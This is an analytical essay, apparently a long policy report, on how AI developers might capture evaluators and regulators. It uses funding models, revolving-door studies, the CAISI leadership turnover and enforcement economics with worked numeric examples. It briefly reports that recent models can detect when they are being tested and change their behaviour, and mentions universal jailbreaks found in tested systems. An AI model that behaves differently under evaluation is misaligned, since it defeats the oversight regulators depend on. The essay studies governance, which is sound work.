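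METR responds to doubts about its independence by pointing to its funding policy. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and free computing credits. It relies on donations, the largest of which, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. The policy rules out the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, but it does not address the criticism about donors, because a donor who owns Anthropic shares could gain if METR were lenient with Anthropic or hard on its rivals. METR could respond by publishing a list of donors and their holdings in AI companies, and capping how much it accepts from anyone on the list.

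METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its donor list is. METR reported holes in Anthropic's monitoring, which an evaluator that wanted to protect the company would be unlikely to do. But the result was not very damaging, because Anthropic had invited the test and could present the findings as proof of its openness. A finding that delayed a profitable release would be stronger evidence of independence.

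Access may be a stronger source of pressure than donations. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which classifies who controls an evaluation's resources. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but computing credits only partly, since the provider can withdraw them. By that measure, METR controls its budget but depends on the developers for nearly everything it needs for its work.

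### A pooled fund for verifiers

States have begun to write rules for private assessors without settling how to pay them. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate qualified IVOs, but companies don't have to use them. Connecticut is trying out up to five IVOs. Illinois goes furthest and will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. Developers will hire and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to give their customers the least trouble. Illinois gave no agency clear power to write detailed rules that might prevent this.

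Brundage and colleagues see the same danger and list most of the alternatives: insurers, pools run by regulators, levies on the whole industry, and payments from businesses that use AI in risky settings. They find payment by insurers or regulators especially promising, but they don't recommend any option because there is so little evidence about how each performs. Several co-authors work for organizations that assess models or insure AI companies, so they have a stake in the answer. Caution about the details is reasonable, but the Gujarat experiment is enough evidence to reject letting a developer both choose and pay its auditor when nobody repeats the auditor's tests.

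Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the law make companies pay into a common fund in advance, with fees that reflect how much work their models need. One public or non-profit body would decide which IVOs are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, choose an IVO for each assessment and pay it. Neither developers nor IVOs could help run the administrator.

IVOs would compete for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test. A committee would compare prices only among the plans that met its technical requirements, and might rotate the work so that the same firms did not always win. A developer could object to an assigned IVO by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick another. The IVO would be paid in stages, for example when it finished collecting data and when it delivered its final report. It would earn nothing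 extra for a favorable finding or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original IVO could block that work.

This design adopts the main lessons of Gujarat, including the repeat tests. Whether it would work depends on having enough IVOs to choose from. If only two teams in the country can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer can get the one it prefers by documenting a conflict of interest with the other. The plan also gives the administrator a lot of power over a small industry. Developers would have no seat on the administrator's board, but they could lobby the legislators who set the fees and the body that approves the budget. IVOs would lobby too, and would have reason to ask for more compulsory assessments whether or not these made anyone safer. Kalkar and colleagues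 themselves work for organizations in the evaluation business.

### Private regulators in competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private assessors a larger role. In their "regulatory markets", the government decides what outcome it wants, such as high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make biological weapons. Licensed private regulators work out how to achieve it, and every developer must hire one. The private regulator can set requirements, monitor the developer and, if the government allows it, impose fines. A developer may switch to another licensed regulator that is cheaper or less disruptive.

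The purpose is to draw private money and talent into inventing better ways to test AI, which Hadfield and Clark think governments do badly. Competition is supposed to reward regulators for doing the job more cheaply but not for doing it worse, because the government would check their results and withdraw the licenses of those that fell short.

The arrangement depends on the government's ability to check what standard each regulator enforces. In the running example, a developer's balance falls with every unit of effort above 2, so it will choose the least demanding licensed regulator. If the government can tell whether a regulator enforces a standard of 10, the market will settle at 10. If it can detect only standards below 6, then even without bribery, a regulator that required 7 would lose its customers to one that required 6, and social welfare would be 42 instead of 50.

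Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger and give two examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities. The law shielded them from liability, and no part of government formally oversaw them. Kalkar and colleagues add that a bank could go to another agency if it did not get the grade it wanted. The other example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its crashes followed years in which the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee the checks it had delegated to the manufacturer.

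Hadfield and Clark argue that a government would have to watch only five or ten private regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies. That makes sense for banks' lending software or self-driving cars. But there are only about five frontier developers, so the government would be watching as many regulators as companies. Hadfield and Clark also expect a real market to be hard to sustain with only two or three customers. A regulator that got half its income from one developer could hardly afford to lose that developer.

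*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government could pay private regulators so that they do good work. In the model, a regulator can invest in good testing, which costs it 1 more than doing poor work and gives it a 60 percent chance of catching a company that neglects safety. A regulator that does not invest catches nobody. Companies can see whether their regulator has invested before they decide how to behave, but the government cannot.

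One option is a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. The other, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays every regulator 1.2 for each company it oversees, and takes the money back if the government discovers unsafe behavior that the regulator missed. The regulator's gain depends on what the companies do:

| Companies are | Bounty, good testing | Bounty, poor testing | Vigilant, good testing | Vigilant, poor testing |
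|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under good testing | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good testing deters companies from neglecting safety, so the regulator pays for tests but catches no one and earns nothing. A bigger bounty doesn't help in the bottom row, where there are no catches to reward. It would help only temporarily, if companies were so used to neglecting safety that they kept doing it under a good regulator. With these numbers, a bounty above about 1.67 would then make good testing worthwhile for the regulator, until companies stopped neglecting safety and the bounty income ended.

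The vigilant payment works in the bottom row as long as it is larger than the extra cost of good testing. If poor testing caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to be larger, above 1.33. Even then, once companies are always safe, a regulator earns more by spending less on its tests, so standards slip and some companies start cutting corners again. In the simulations, the market therefore goes through periods of poor testing.

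Bova and colleagues also use the model to compare private regulators with a government regulator that tests equally well. The government deters more unsafe behavior, but it also slows companies down when the risks are low and society would prefer speed. Private regulators do this less because they stop investing when testing has little effect. Bova and colleagues add that if AI does enough harm to outsiders, being too strict is no longer an important concern. Private regulators then lose their main advantage.

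The model assigns each company a regulator, much as in Gujarat, so regulators never compete for customers. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the published version, states that the model leaves out what drives competition, and that developers would probably pay more to auditors they expected to judge them kindly. It also reports that the benefits of the payments shrink when there are 10 AI companies instead of 50. The model therefore supports the vigilant payment but not the idea that competition prevents capture. Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fund could use the payment directly by taking back an IVO's fee when a repeat test turned up something the IVO should have found.

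Competition changes where capture would happen. If there is a single public regulator, a developer has to influence it. In a market, the developer can choose a lenient private regulator and needs the government only to leave that regulator's license in place. The private regulators would also want to keep their licenses, so the licensing office would face pressure from two industries. But the office would get reports on similar models from several competing regulators, some of which might expose a rival for cheating.

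The licensing office would still need people who can test a frontier model themselves, or it could never find out what a private regulator had missed. It would not have to test everything, since repeating a random share of the measurements was enough to help in Gujarat. But it would have to test before a disaster, because taking back a fee would not help once a missed fault had let someone release a disease.

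## Staff who move between regulators and developers

A government that wants to test frontier models, or to check a private regulator's tests, has to hire people who understand how the models work. Most of those people work for the developers, and many hold shares in them. Once in government, some may favor a past or future employer, but staff with no ties to the industry will depend on developers to explain the models to them.

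In the running example, an uninformed official who believes the developer's low estimate of the harm to others sets the standard at 6, and social welfare is 42. A former employee of the developer knows the true figure but gives the developer's profit a capture weight of 0.25, so they set the standard at 8.4, and social welfare is 48.7. The former employee produces higher welfare than the uninformed official as long as the capture weight stays below 1. But a government cannot observe a candidate's capture weight and has to guess it from their past jobs, shares and plans.

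Shares create the clearest conflict of interest. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a 0.001 percent stake is worth $15 million. If a bad test result cut the share price by 1 percent, the owner would lose $150,000, about three-quarters of the maximum salary for most federal scientists.

### Four effects of the revolving door

The revolving door can affect a regulator's decisions in at least four ways, and each should leave different evidence.

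| Effect | How it works | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency to win a later job | An official goes easy on a company that might hire them | Gentler decisions for the future employer, especially when it is hiring |
| Toughness to show skill | An official impresses employers by winning hard cases | Tougher decisions by officials who later leave |
| Inherited outlook | A former employee keeps the industry's assumptions | Decisions that fit those assumptions, even with no job in prospect |
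| Gained expertise | Former employees know the business, and former officials know the rules | Fewer mistakes by the regulator, and more hiring by companies when rules are strict |

Regulators can also adopt the industry's outlook, which is the hardest form of influence to observe. James Kwak, a law professor, called this "cultural capture" in a 2014 chapter on the financial crisis. He argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people they know socially. This can happen even to officials who never work in the industry. In AI, the social ties are close. CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting page from December 2025. The office makes it easier to hire people who already live in the city, and it puts staff near OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also there.

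Former staff do not always sympathize with the developer they left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before his shares would have become his to keep. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. In 2024 some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, reportedly objected to hiring Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that has given large sums to AI safety research. Former lab researchers may therefore share assumptions that make a regulator stricter about catastrophic risks and less interested in other harms such as discrimination.

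### Evidence from patents, fraud cases and banks

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners often go on to work for firms that file patent applications. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), linked examiners' decisions to their later jobs. Examiners granted patents to the firms that later hired them 10 to 20 percent more often than otherwise expected. They showed much of the same leniency toward other firms that might have hired them, and were most lenient in years when firms were hiring.

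An examiner might join a firm because it files good applications in the examiner's specialty, which would produce the same pattern without favoritism. But the extra patents later received fewer citations, which suggests they were weaker. Because citations are an imperfect measure of quality, this makes the innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), they followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a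 defendant. Cases tended to end more harshly when the lawyers on them later left for private law firms, though the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

Good lawyers win more cases and get more job offers, so the overall result does not prove that the prospect of a job made anyone try harder. But it is evidence against the idea that officials who leave for the private sector were usually lenient toward it.

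David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used the public CVs of a large sample of American bank regulators to study staff movement in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). More regulators left for private jobs during booms, and educated staff stayed for shorter periods than they once had. More people also moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency, they should have hired more regulators when enforcement was weak.

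Lucca and colleagues preferred an explanation they called regulatory schooling, in which officials learn complicated rules and banks later hire them for that knowledge. Schooling has a drawback, because officials who expect to profit from complexity have a reason to prefer complicated rules. The study compared whole states and periods, so it could not test for favors to a particular bank. A few supervisors could have gone easy on their future employers without noticeably changing the totals.

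Studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers reach different results partly because the jobs differ. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few outsiders check, and a firm that benefits from them may later hire the examiner. An SEC lawyer fights a few public cases, where opposing lawyers can see the SEC lawyer's skill. Law firms that defend companies against the SEC want to hire people who know how to win such cases, and they do not lose money when the SEC beats another firm's client.

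The prospect of an industry job can give the same person a reason to do good work and a reason to favor a future employer. Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) studied analysts at credit rating agencies who later moved to investment banks. They were more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities, but they tended to overrate securities underwritten by the bank that later hired them. Someone who looks only at an official's average toughness can therefore miss a favor to one company.

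Like SEC lawyers, AI evaluators can demonstrate skills that the industry hires for. Developers employ people to attack their own models, so finding a serious fault shows an evaluator can do that work. But the developer harmed by the finding may also be the one hiring, as with the patent examiners. There are also only about five frontier developers, so an evaluator who annoys one loses a large part of the job market.

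Staff probably have more to gain from being tough on developers when their findings are published. If a public report describes a fault, every developer, university and independent evaluator can see who found it. Only the government and the developer know about a secret result, and the developer may have wanted a milder one. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so its staff now have less to gain from being tough.

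### Who runs CAISI

CAISI has had trouble keeping staff and directors. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, took the job in early 2024 and oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She left in February 2025, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and later joined Anthropic. There is no obvious favor to explain the job, since the agreements covered both companies, but she now works for a company whose government testing she set up.

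Two weeks after Kelly's departure, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was about to fire all its probationary employees, mostly recent hires with little job protection. Up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff were at risk, according to Fortune (2025). The AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old, so an unusually high share of its staff were recent hires. Kevin Frazier argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025) that the planned cuts would undermine the federal government's ability to work on AI and probably delay Trump's own goals.

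NIST dismissed far fewer people than that in the first round, so early descriptions of the institute as "gutted" overstated the effect of the dismissals alone. But staff who can test frontier models can leave before they learn whether they will lose their jobs, because developers will hire them at several times the pay.

By December 2025 CAISI was recruiting again, and its page advertised federal jobs and guest researcher posts for software engineers, AI researchers, and experts in cybersecurity and biology. Trump's AI Action Plan had given the center 17 tasks, from evaluating models to writing voluntary guidelines. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff author, left the government in August 2025. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on its frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball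 often criticizes both the industry and the government in public, so OpenAI probably hired him more for his knowledge of Washington than to reward a favor.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was out within days. The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a later summary by MeriTalk. A Commerce Department official instead told the Daily Signal that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department "decided to move in a different direction", but gave no reason (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

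The reason for Burns's departure matters more than whether Burns had fully started the job. The department did not confirm the Post's explanation, but it fits the circumstances. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall had also worked at the Office of Naval Research and spent three years as a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Bennet mentions no job at an AI developer. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement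 had simply called Fall the next director. The department gave no further details (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*).

Arvind Raman, NIST's director and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been CAISI's acting director since then. Because he runs both, CAISI has only part of his attention. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*, but it had not done so by early November. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

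The White House has also taken a more direct part in running the center. Around April, the month Burns was removed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage it jointly with the department. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays these details from a report in The Information. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

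### Protection from capture or political control?

Burns's background was a reasonable concern because the director of CAISI oversees tests of Anthropic's models, and someone who came from Anthropic might trust its methods too readily or hope to go back. Keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic would have left one of the most important developers outside the director's job. A government with a general rule against appointing people straight from a frontier developer could reasonably have turned Burns down.

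The administration has not followed such a rule. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but the reported objection was only to Anthropic. Trump's first AI czar, David Sacks, and senior AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists. In 2025 the White House gave Sacks written waivers to work on AI policy despite his financial interests. In November 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir, to lead the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The administration was thought to want someone from a well-known technology company, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*. Palantir does not train frontier models and CISA does not regulate them, so LoSapio's conflict is smaller than Burns's would have been. But Palantir sells to the government, and the administration seems to have counted his job there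 in his favor.

The removal therefore looks mainly like political control, with some protection from capture as a side effect. It kept one developer's former employee out of the job, and it signaled to CAISI's future directors that a tie to a company out of favor with the White House could end their career there. An evaluator who wanted to keep their job might hesitate to report that Anthropic's model was safer than a rival's. That hesitation would distort the test results even if no company had lobbied for it.

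The move toward the White House has similar advantages and risks. Critics told the Associated Press that the center's findings could be changed or toned down in deference to the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to Trump might bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen. A developer with friends in the White House would have fewer people to persuade than if the center's work went through career scientists at NIST, but one with enemies there, as Anthropic had in the spring, would have more to fear.

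The Burns decision directly deprived CAISI of expertise. Burns had done research on how to supervise models more capable than their supervisors, a problem close to CAISI's work. Fall had managed large scientific organizations, which is also useful experience for a director, but was gone in three months. Researchers at other developers now have to consider that leaving a well-paid job for CAISI could mean losing both jobs within a week. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

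### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute has done more to recruit from developers. Google DeepMind, based in London, gives it a large pool of researchers nearby but also competes for them. The institute's early technical leaders included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, Jade Leung from OpenAI and Christopher Summerfield from DeepMind. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, was an investor with stakes in many AI companies, including Anthropic, and agreed to measures to manage the resulting conflicts of interest.

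| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for technical staff | Normally up to just under $200,000 a year | About £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a special allowance | Basic pay from about €4,000 a month, plus allowances |
| Main sources of staff | Government, universities, non-profits and industry | Universities, government and developers | The Commission and other employers, normally EU citizens only |
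| Temporary staff | Guest researchers | Secondees, who under civil service rules may come from companies | Experts seconded mainly by national governments |
| Jobs after leaving | Allowed, with limits on contacting the government | May need permission for up to two years | Staff must report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid them |

The institute's top salaries are much higher than what British civil servants normally earn, and more than half of the highest salary is an allowance for technical skill. Even that salary is far below what a frontier developer pays, so the institute attracts people who value the work or the public purpose enough to accept a pay cut. They may also be less likely than most to trade favors for a job, although nobody has tested that.

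The institute's published work gives little sign that its former lab researchers protect their old employers. In December 2025 it reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in every system it had tested. Because the finding applied to all the companies, it is weaker evidence on whether staff would favour a former employer. The institute also cannot stop a release, so the consequences of such a finding for a developer are some embarrassment and a repair. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a new regulator to oversee frontier development. If the institute's staff moved to that regulator, their decisions and friendship would be worth much more to developers.

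British civil servants must declare shareholdings that their official position could benefit, and their department can tell them to sell if managers judge it necessary. The rules on jobs after leaving government are looser. Rishi Sunak, who launched the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for two years after he left office, a period that ended in July 2026.

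The EU AI Office has stricter rules on paper. Staff may not keep or acquire an interest in a company under the Commission's authority if the interest is large enough to impair their independence. Anyone who leaves must report any new job they take within two years, and the Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, urged the Commission in 2022 to be more willing to forbid such jobs temporarily, so the Commission may not be using this power fully.

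The AI Office has a harder time recruiting. Many of its technical staff have temporary contracts of at most six years. Allowances and low EU taxes make the pay better than it looks, but the nationality rule excludes most Americans and, since Brexit, most of the British researchers around DeepMind. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors to provide about €9 million of technical help in assessing risks from general-purpose models. Contractors may also work for developers, so hiring them moves the conflict of interest outside the office, where the staff rules do not apply.

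The office can also consult a scientific panel, which can warn it about dangerous models. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of every AI provider. This requirement is easier to impose on an adviser who keeps a university post than on a full-time employee, though many university researchers depend on developers for computing power or funding.

The AI Office can now fine developers, which makes former officials who know how it decides cases more valuable to them. The regulatory schooling hypothesis therefore predicts that developers will hire more of its staff.

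### What the remedies would cost

A cooling-off period bars officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave. American bank examiners already have one. A senior examiner who has had broad responsibility for a bank may not take pay from it for a year after leaving the regulator. This prevents a bank from offering a job during an inspection, but the examiner can still work elsewhere in the industry.

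The same rule would be much harsher in AI. A CAISI evaluator might test models from all five leading developers in a year, so a ban on joining any company the evaluator had tested would cover almost every employer that needs the evaluator's skills. A year's wait is also long in a field where a model can be out of date within months, and some of the best candidates would never apply.

The government could pay former staff during the ban. If CAISI had 30 evaluators who each cost $200,000 a year and stayed for three years, ten would leave each year, and paying them for a year would cost $2 million, a fifth of the center's $10 million budget. That seems worthwhile if an unpaid ban would drive candidates away, but it is a lot for an agency this small. The cost would fall if the ban exempted jobs at universities and independent evaluators, because many former staff would take those jobs instead.

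Developers might support a short ban on evaluators joining AI companies because it would protect their secrets. Without one, an evaluator who has studied Google's unreleased model could take what they learned to OpenAI. A developer that feared this could refuse to show CAISI anything important.

Recusal, which means staying out of decisions about a particular company, is less burdensome. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year unless the agency authorizes them to take part. If the center's work were spread evenly over five developers, an evaluator from Anthropic would have to stay out of a fifth of it. A director from Anthropic would have to stay out of much more, because the director has to compare the companies and decide which risks come first.

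Recusal works poorly when an evaluator owns shares in a developer. An evaluator who owns Anthropic stock and stays out of Anthropic's tests can still raise the stock's value by being harsh on OpenAI. To remove the conflict, the evaluator would have to stay out of every frontier developer's tests, which would leave them no work. Selling the shares is a better remedy, and US law already makes it easier. Officials who must sell to avoid a conflict can defer the capital gains tax if they put the money into approved funds, so they give up only the shares' future growth.

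Unvested shares are a bigger obstacle. Researchers who leave a developer usually lose them, as Coxon did, and the loss may exceed many years of government pay. A developer could let staff who join a regulator keep their unvested shares, but they would owe it a large favor and still own stock in the company. A cash payment would avoid the stock ownership but not the favor. Federal rules require officials to stay out of a former employer's business for two years if it gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 when they left. A government that wanted to hire these people would do better to pay a signing bonus itself or recruit them soon after a vesting date.

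Rotation moves officials between companies before they grow too close to one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at a plant, and American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years. An evaluator embedded in an AI developer's office would need to move sooner, after perhaps a year. Each move would take away knowledge of the developer's systems that a successor needs months to acquire, though an overlap between the two would preserve some of it. Rotation weakens loyalty to one company, but an evaluator who moves from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then to Google's still works every day with people who build frontier models.

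Mixed teams address that problem better. A regulator could pair each evaluator who came from a developer with one from a university, the military or another safety field such as aviation, and have both write down their judgments before discussing them. Comparing these judgments would show whether former developer staff were consistently more lenient on the same models, which the regulator cannot learn from CVs. But pairs need more staff, and some outsiders would take a year or more to become useful.

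Higher pay is the only remedy that adds expertise. Congress already lets the SEC and the bank regulators pay more than the normal federal scale. Paying each of 30 evaluators an extra $300,000 a year would cost $9 million, nearly doubling CAISI's budget. The raise would not match the developers' offers, but it would give officials less to gain from their next job and so less reason to be lenient. It might also help people who like the work but face San Francisco housing costs stay longer.

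Money would not change an inherited outlook or protect a director whom the White House wants to remove. To protect the director, Congress could set a fixed term and require a stated reason for dismissal. The Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials this way, so a law requiring the center to publish its test results on a schedule may be safer. A political appointee could still dismiss the director, but would find it harder to keep the staff's findings from the public.

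## How influence weakens enforcement

Skilled and independent staff cannot make developers safer if their agency rarely acts on what they find. A law can lose its force without any change to its text, because a company that cares mainly about profit compares the cost of obeying with the expected penalty. A developer can therefore gain as much by using its influence to reduce the chance of punishment or the size of the fine as by getting the law changed.

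Failing to enforce a regulation attracts less attention than rewriting it. An American agency normally has to seek public comment before it weakens a regulation, but it can stop enforcing one without doing so. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court told judges to presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

### Where a rule can lose its force

| Point | What can go wrong while the text stays the same | What it lowers |
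|---|---|---|
| Inspection budget | The agency has too few people to check most models | Chance of punishment |
| Access to models | The developer shows inspectors a model late, or only part of what they need | Chance |
| Finding of a violation | Vague terms let the developer argue that it broke no rule | Chance |
| Settlement | The agency drops a case in return for a small payment and a promise | Size of the penalty |
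| Size of fines | The maximum stays fixed while the company grows | Size |
| Publication | Customers, insurers and courts never hear of the violation | Both |
| Delegation | The company's own employees do the checking | Chance |

Agencies settle because trials are slow and uncertain, and a company with more lawyers than the agency can make them slower. Ambition sometimes makes enforcement tougher, since SEC lawyers who later left for private firms tended to get harsher outcomes. A settlement can still be good for the public if the company promises real changes and somebody checks that it makes them.

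Enforcement can also fail without industry influence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior. An inspector with full access to a model's weights and training logs may therefore still miss a violation. Unclear definitions can also weaken enforcement. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but four years later nobody had settled which incidents count, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

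### What the expected penalty can enforce

Left alone, the developer in the running example makes 2 units of safety effort and has a balance of 2. At a standard of *s* its balance is 2*s* − *s*²/2, so obeying costs it

2 − (2*s* − *s*²/2) = (*s* − 2)²/2.

It obeys only if the expected penalty is at least that large. For the ideal standard of 10, the cost of obeying is 32.

If the fine is 50 and the chance of punishment is 0.8, the expected penalty is 40 and the developer obeys. If the chance is 0.4, the expected penalty is 20 and the developer breaks the rule. Because the fine is the same for small and large violations, the developer has no reason to stop reducing its effort at 9 or 6, so it goes down to 2.

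With an expected penalty of 20, the highest standard the regulator can enforce is about 8.3, where (*s* − 2)²/2 = 20.

| Standard | Chance of punishment | Developer's effort | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 18 |
| 8.3 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 48.6 |

(The fine only moves money from the developer to the government, so it does not change social welfare. The table leaves out the cost of inspections.)

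The weaker rule gives much more safety than the strict one because the developer obeys it. A company that asks for a "realistic" standard may therefore be right. But the argument takes the low chance of punishment as given, and companies can help cause it. A developer could lobby for a smaller inspection budget and then point out that nobody can enforce the standard. Cutting the standard from 10 to 8.3 saves the developer 12 and lowers social welfare by only 1.4, so officials will find the cut easy to accept. If the chance of punishment then halves again, to 0.2, the highest enforceable standard is about 6.5 and welfare is 43.8.

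The regulator could instead raise the fine to 80. Even at a chance of 0.4, the expected penalty would be 32 and the developer would meet the standard of 10. A larger fine costs nothing to a company that obeys, so one useful test of good faith is whether a company that complains that a standard is unenforceable would accept a larger fine or more inspectors.

The regulator could instead set a fine that grows with the shortfall. If the developer paid 6.25 for each unit of effort below 10, the maximum fine would still be 50. With a 0.4 chance of being fined, the developer would save 2.5 in expected fines for each extra unit of effort, so it would choose 4.5 units and welfare would be 34.9. That is higher than 18 but well below the welfare from a fixed fine with a standard the regulator can enforce.

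Companies have one good reason to oppose larger fines, which is that inspectors make mistakes. *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement* (Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel, 2023), which builds on Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime and punishment, models investigations that sometimes turn up evidence against a company that obeyed the rules. A fine then deters violations only to the extent that violators are more likely to be punished than companies that comply. If the regulator in the running example punishes 80 percent of violators but also 20 percent of developers that comply, the difference is 0.6 and the deterrent is 30. That is too weak to enforce the standard of 10, even though the regulator catches as many violators as before. Tests of AI models are still unreliable enough for this to matter, so a regulator may gain more from improving its tests than from running more of them.

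### Banks that lobby

Some of the most direct evidence that influence reduces punishment comes from American banks. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert 2019) found that federal supervisors were 44.7 percent less likely to start an enforcement action against banks that lobbied than against banks that did not. The study counted only severe, public actions against the bank itself, such as an order to stop an unsafe practice.

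Banks that lobby are hard to compare with other banks because they are often larger, and because a bank in trouble has more reason to lobby. Lambert (2015), an earlier version of the study that used data from 1999 to 2012, controlled for size and for measures that stand in for each of the six parts of the supervisors' rating of a bank. It also matched lobbying banks with similar banks that did not lobby.

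Lambert then used two instruments, which are factors that should affect whether supervisors punish a bank only by affecting whether it lobbies. One was the distance from the bank's headquarters to Washington, which makes lobbying more expensive. The other was the number of offices the bank had at the start. Distance is more convincing, because a bank that starts large probably stays large, and supervisors may hesitate to act against a large bank whether or not it lobbies. The result held when Lambert repeated the tests without the large banks.

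*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert's summary of the research published by the Cato Institute, reports that each additional year of lobbying experience lowered the chance of an enforcement action by 11.4 percent. The effect was strongest for national banks that lobbied their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which is funded by those banks' fees. In the 2015 version, lobbyists who had held public office were more effective than others.

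Fewer penalties do not prove capture, because a sound bank might lobby to show its supervisor that it is sound. Lambert tested this explanation by looking at how the banks fared. Those that lobbied had a 12 percent higher risk of default and an almost 50 percent lower return on assets than their peers, whereas sound banks should have done better. Lambert concluded that the results fit capture better than this explanation, but accepted that some of the lobbying may also have informed supervisors.

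Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel studied 173 large bank holding companies and their subsidiaries and reached a different conclusion. Banks that lobbied faced fewer enforcement actions if their parent company was well governed and more if it was badly governed. Lobbying was also followed by better performance, though only at the well-governed companies. This suggests that supervisors use what lobbyists tell them and can tell good banks from bad. But well-governed companies may simply be better at lobbying, and this sample leaves out the small banks that Lambert included. The two studies don't establish how much of the leniency harmed the public.

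In Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel's model, regulators also have a reason to go easy on some violators. A regulator with limited staff does best to spare companies that no penalty could deter and spend its time on those it can influence. Frontier developers may often be impossible to deter, since a release can be worth far more than any fine. But this reasoning depends on punishment being the regulator's only tool, so it does not hold for a regulator that can block a release.

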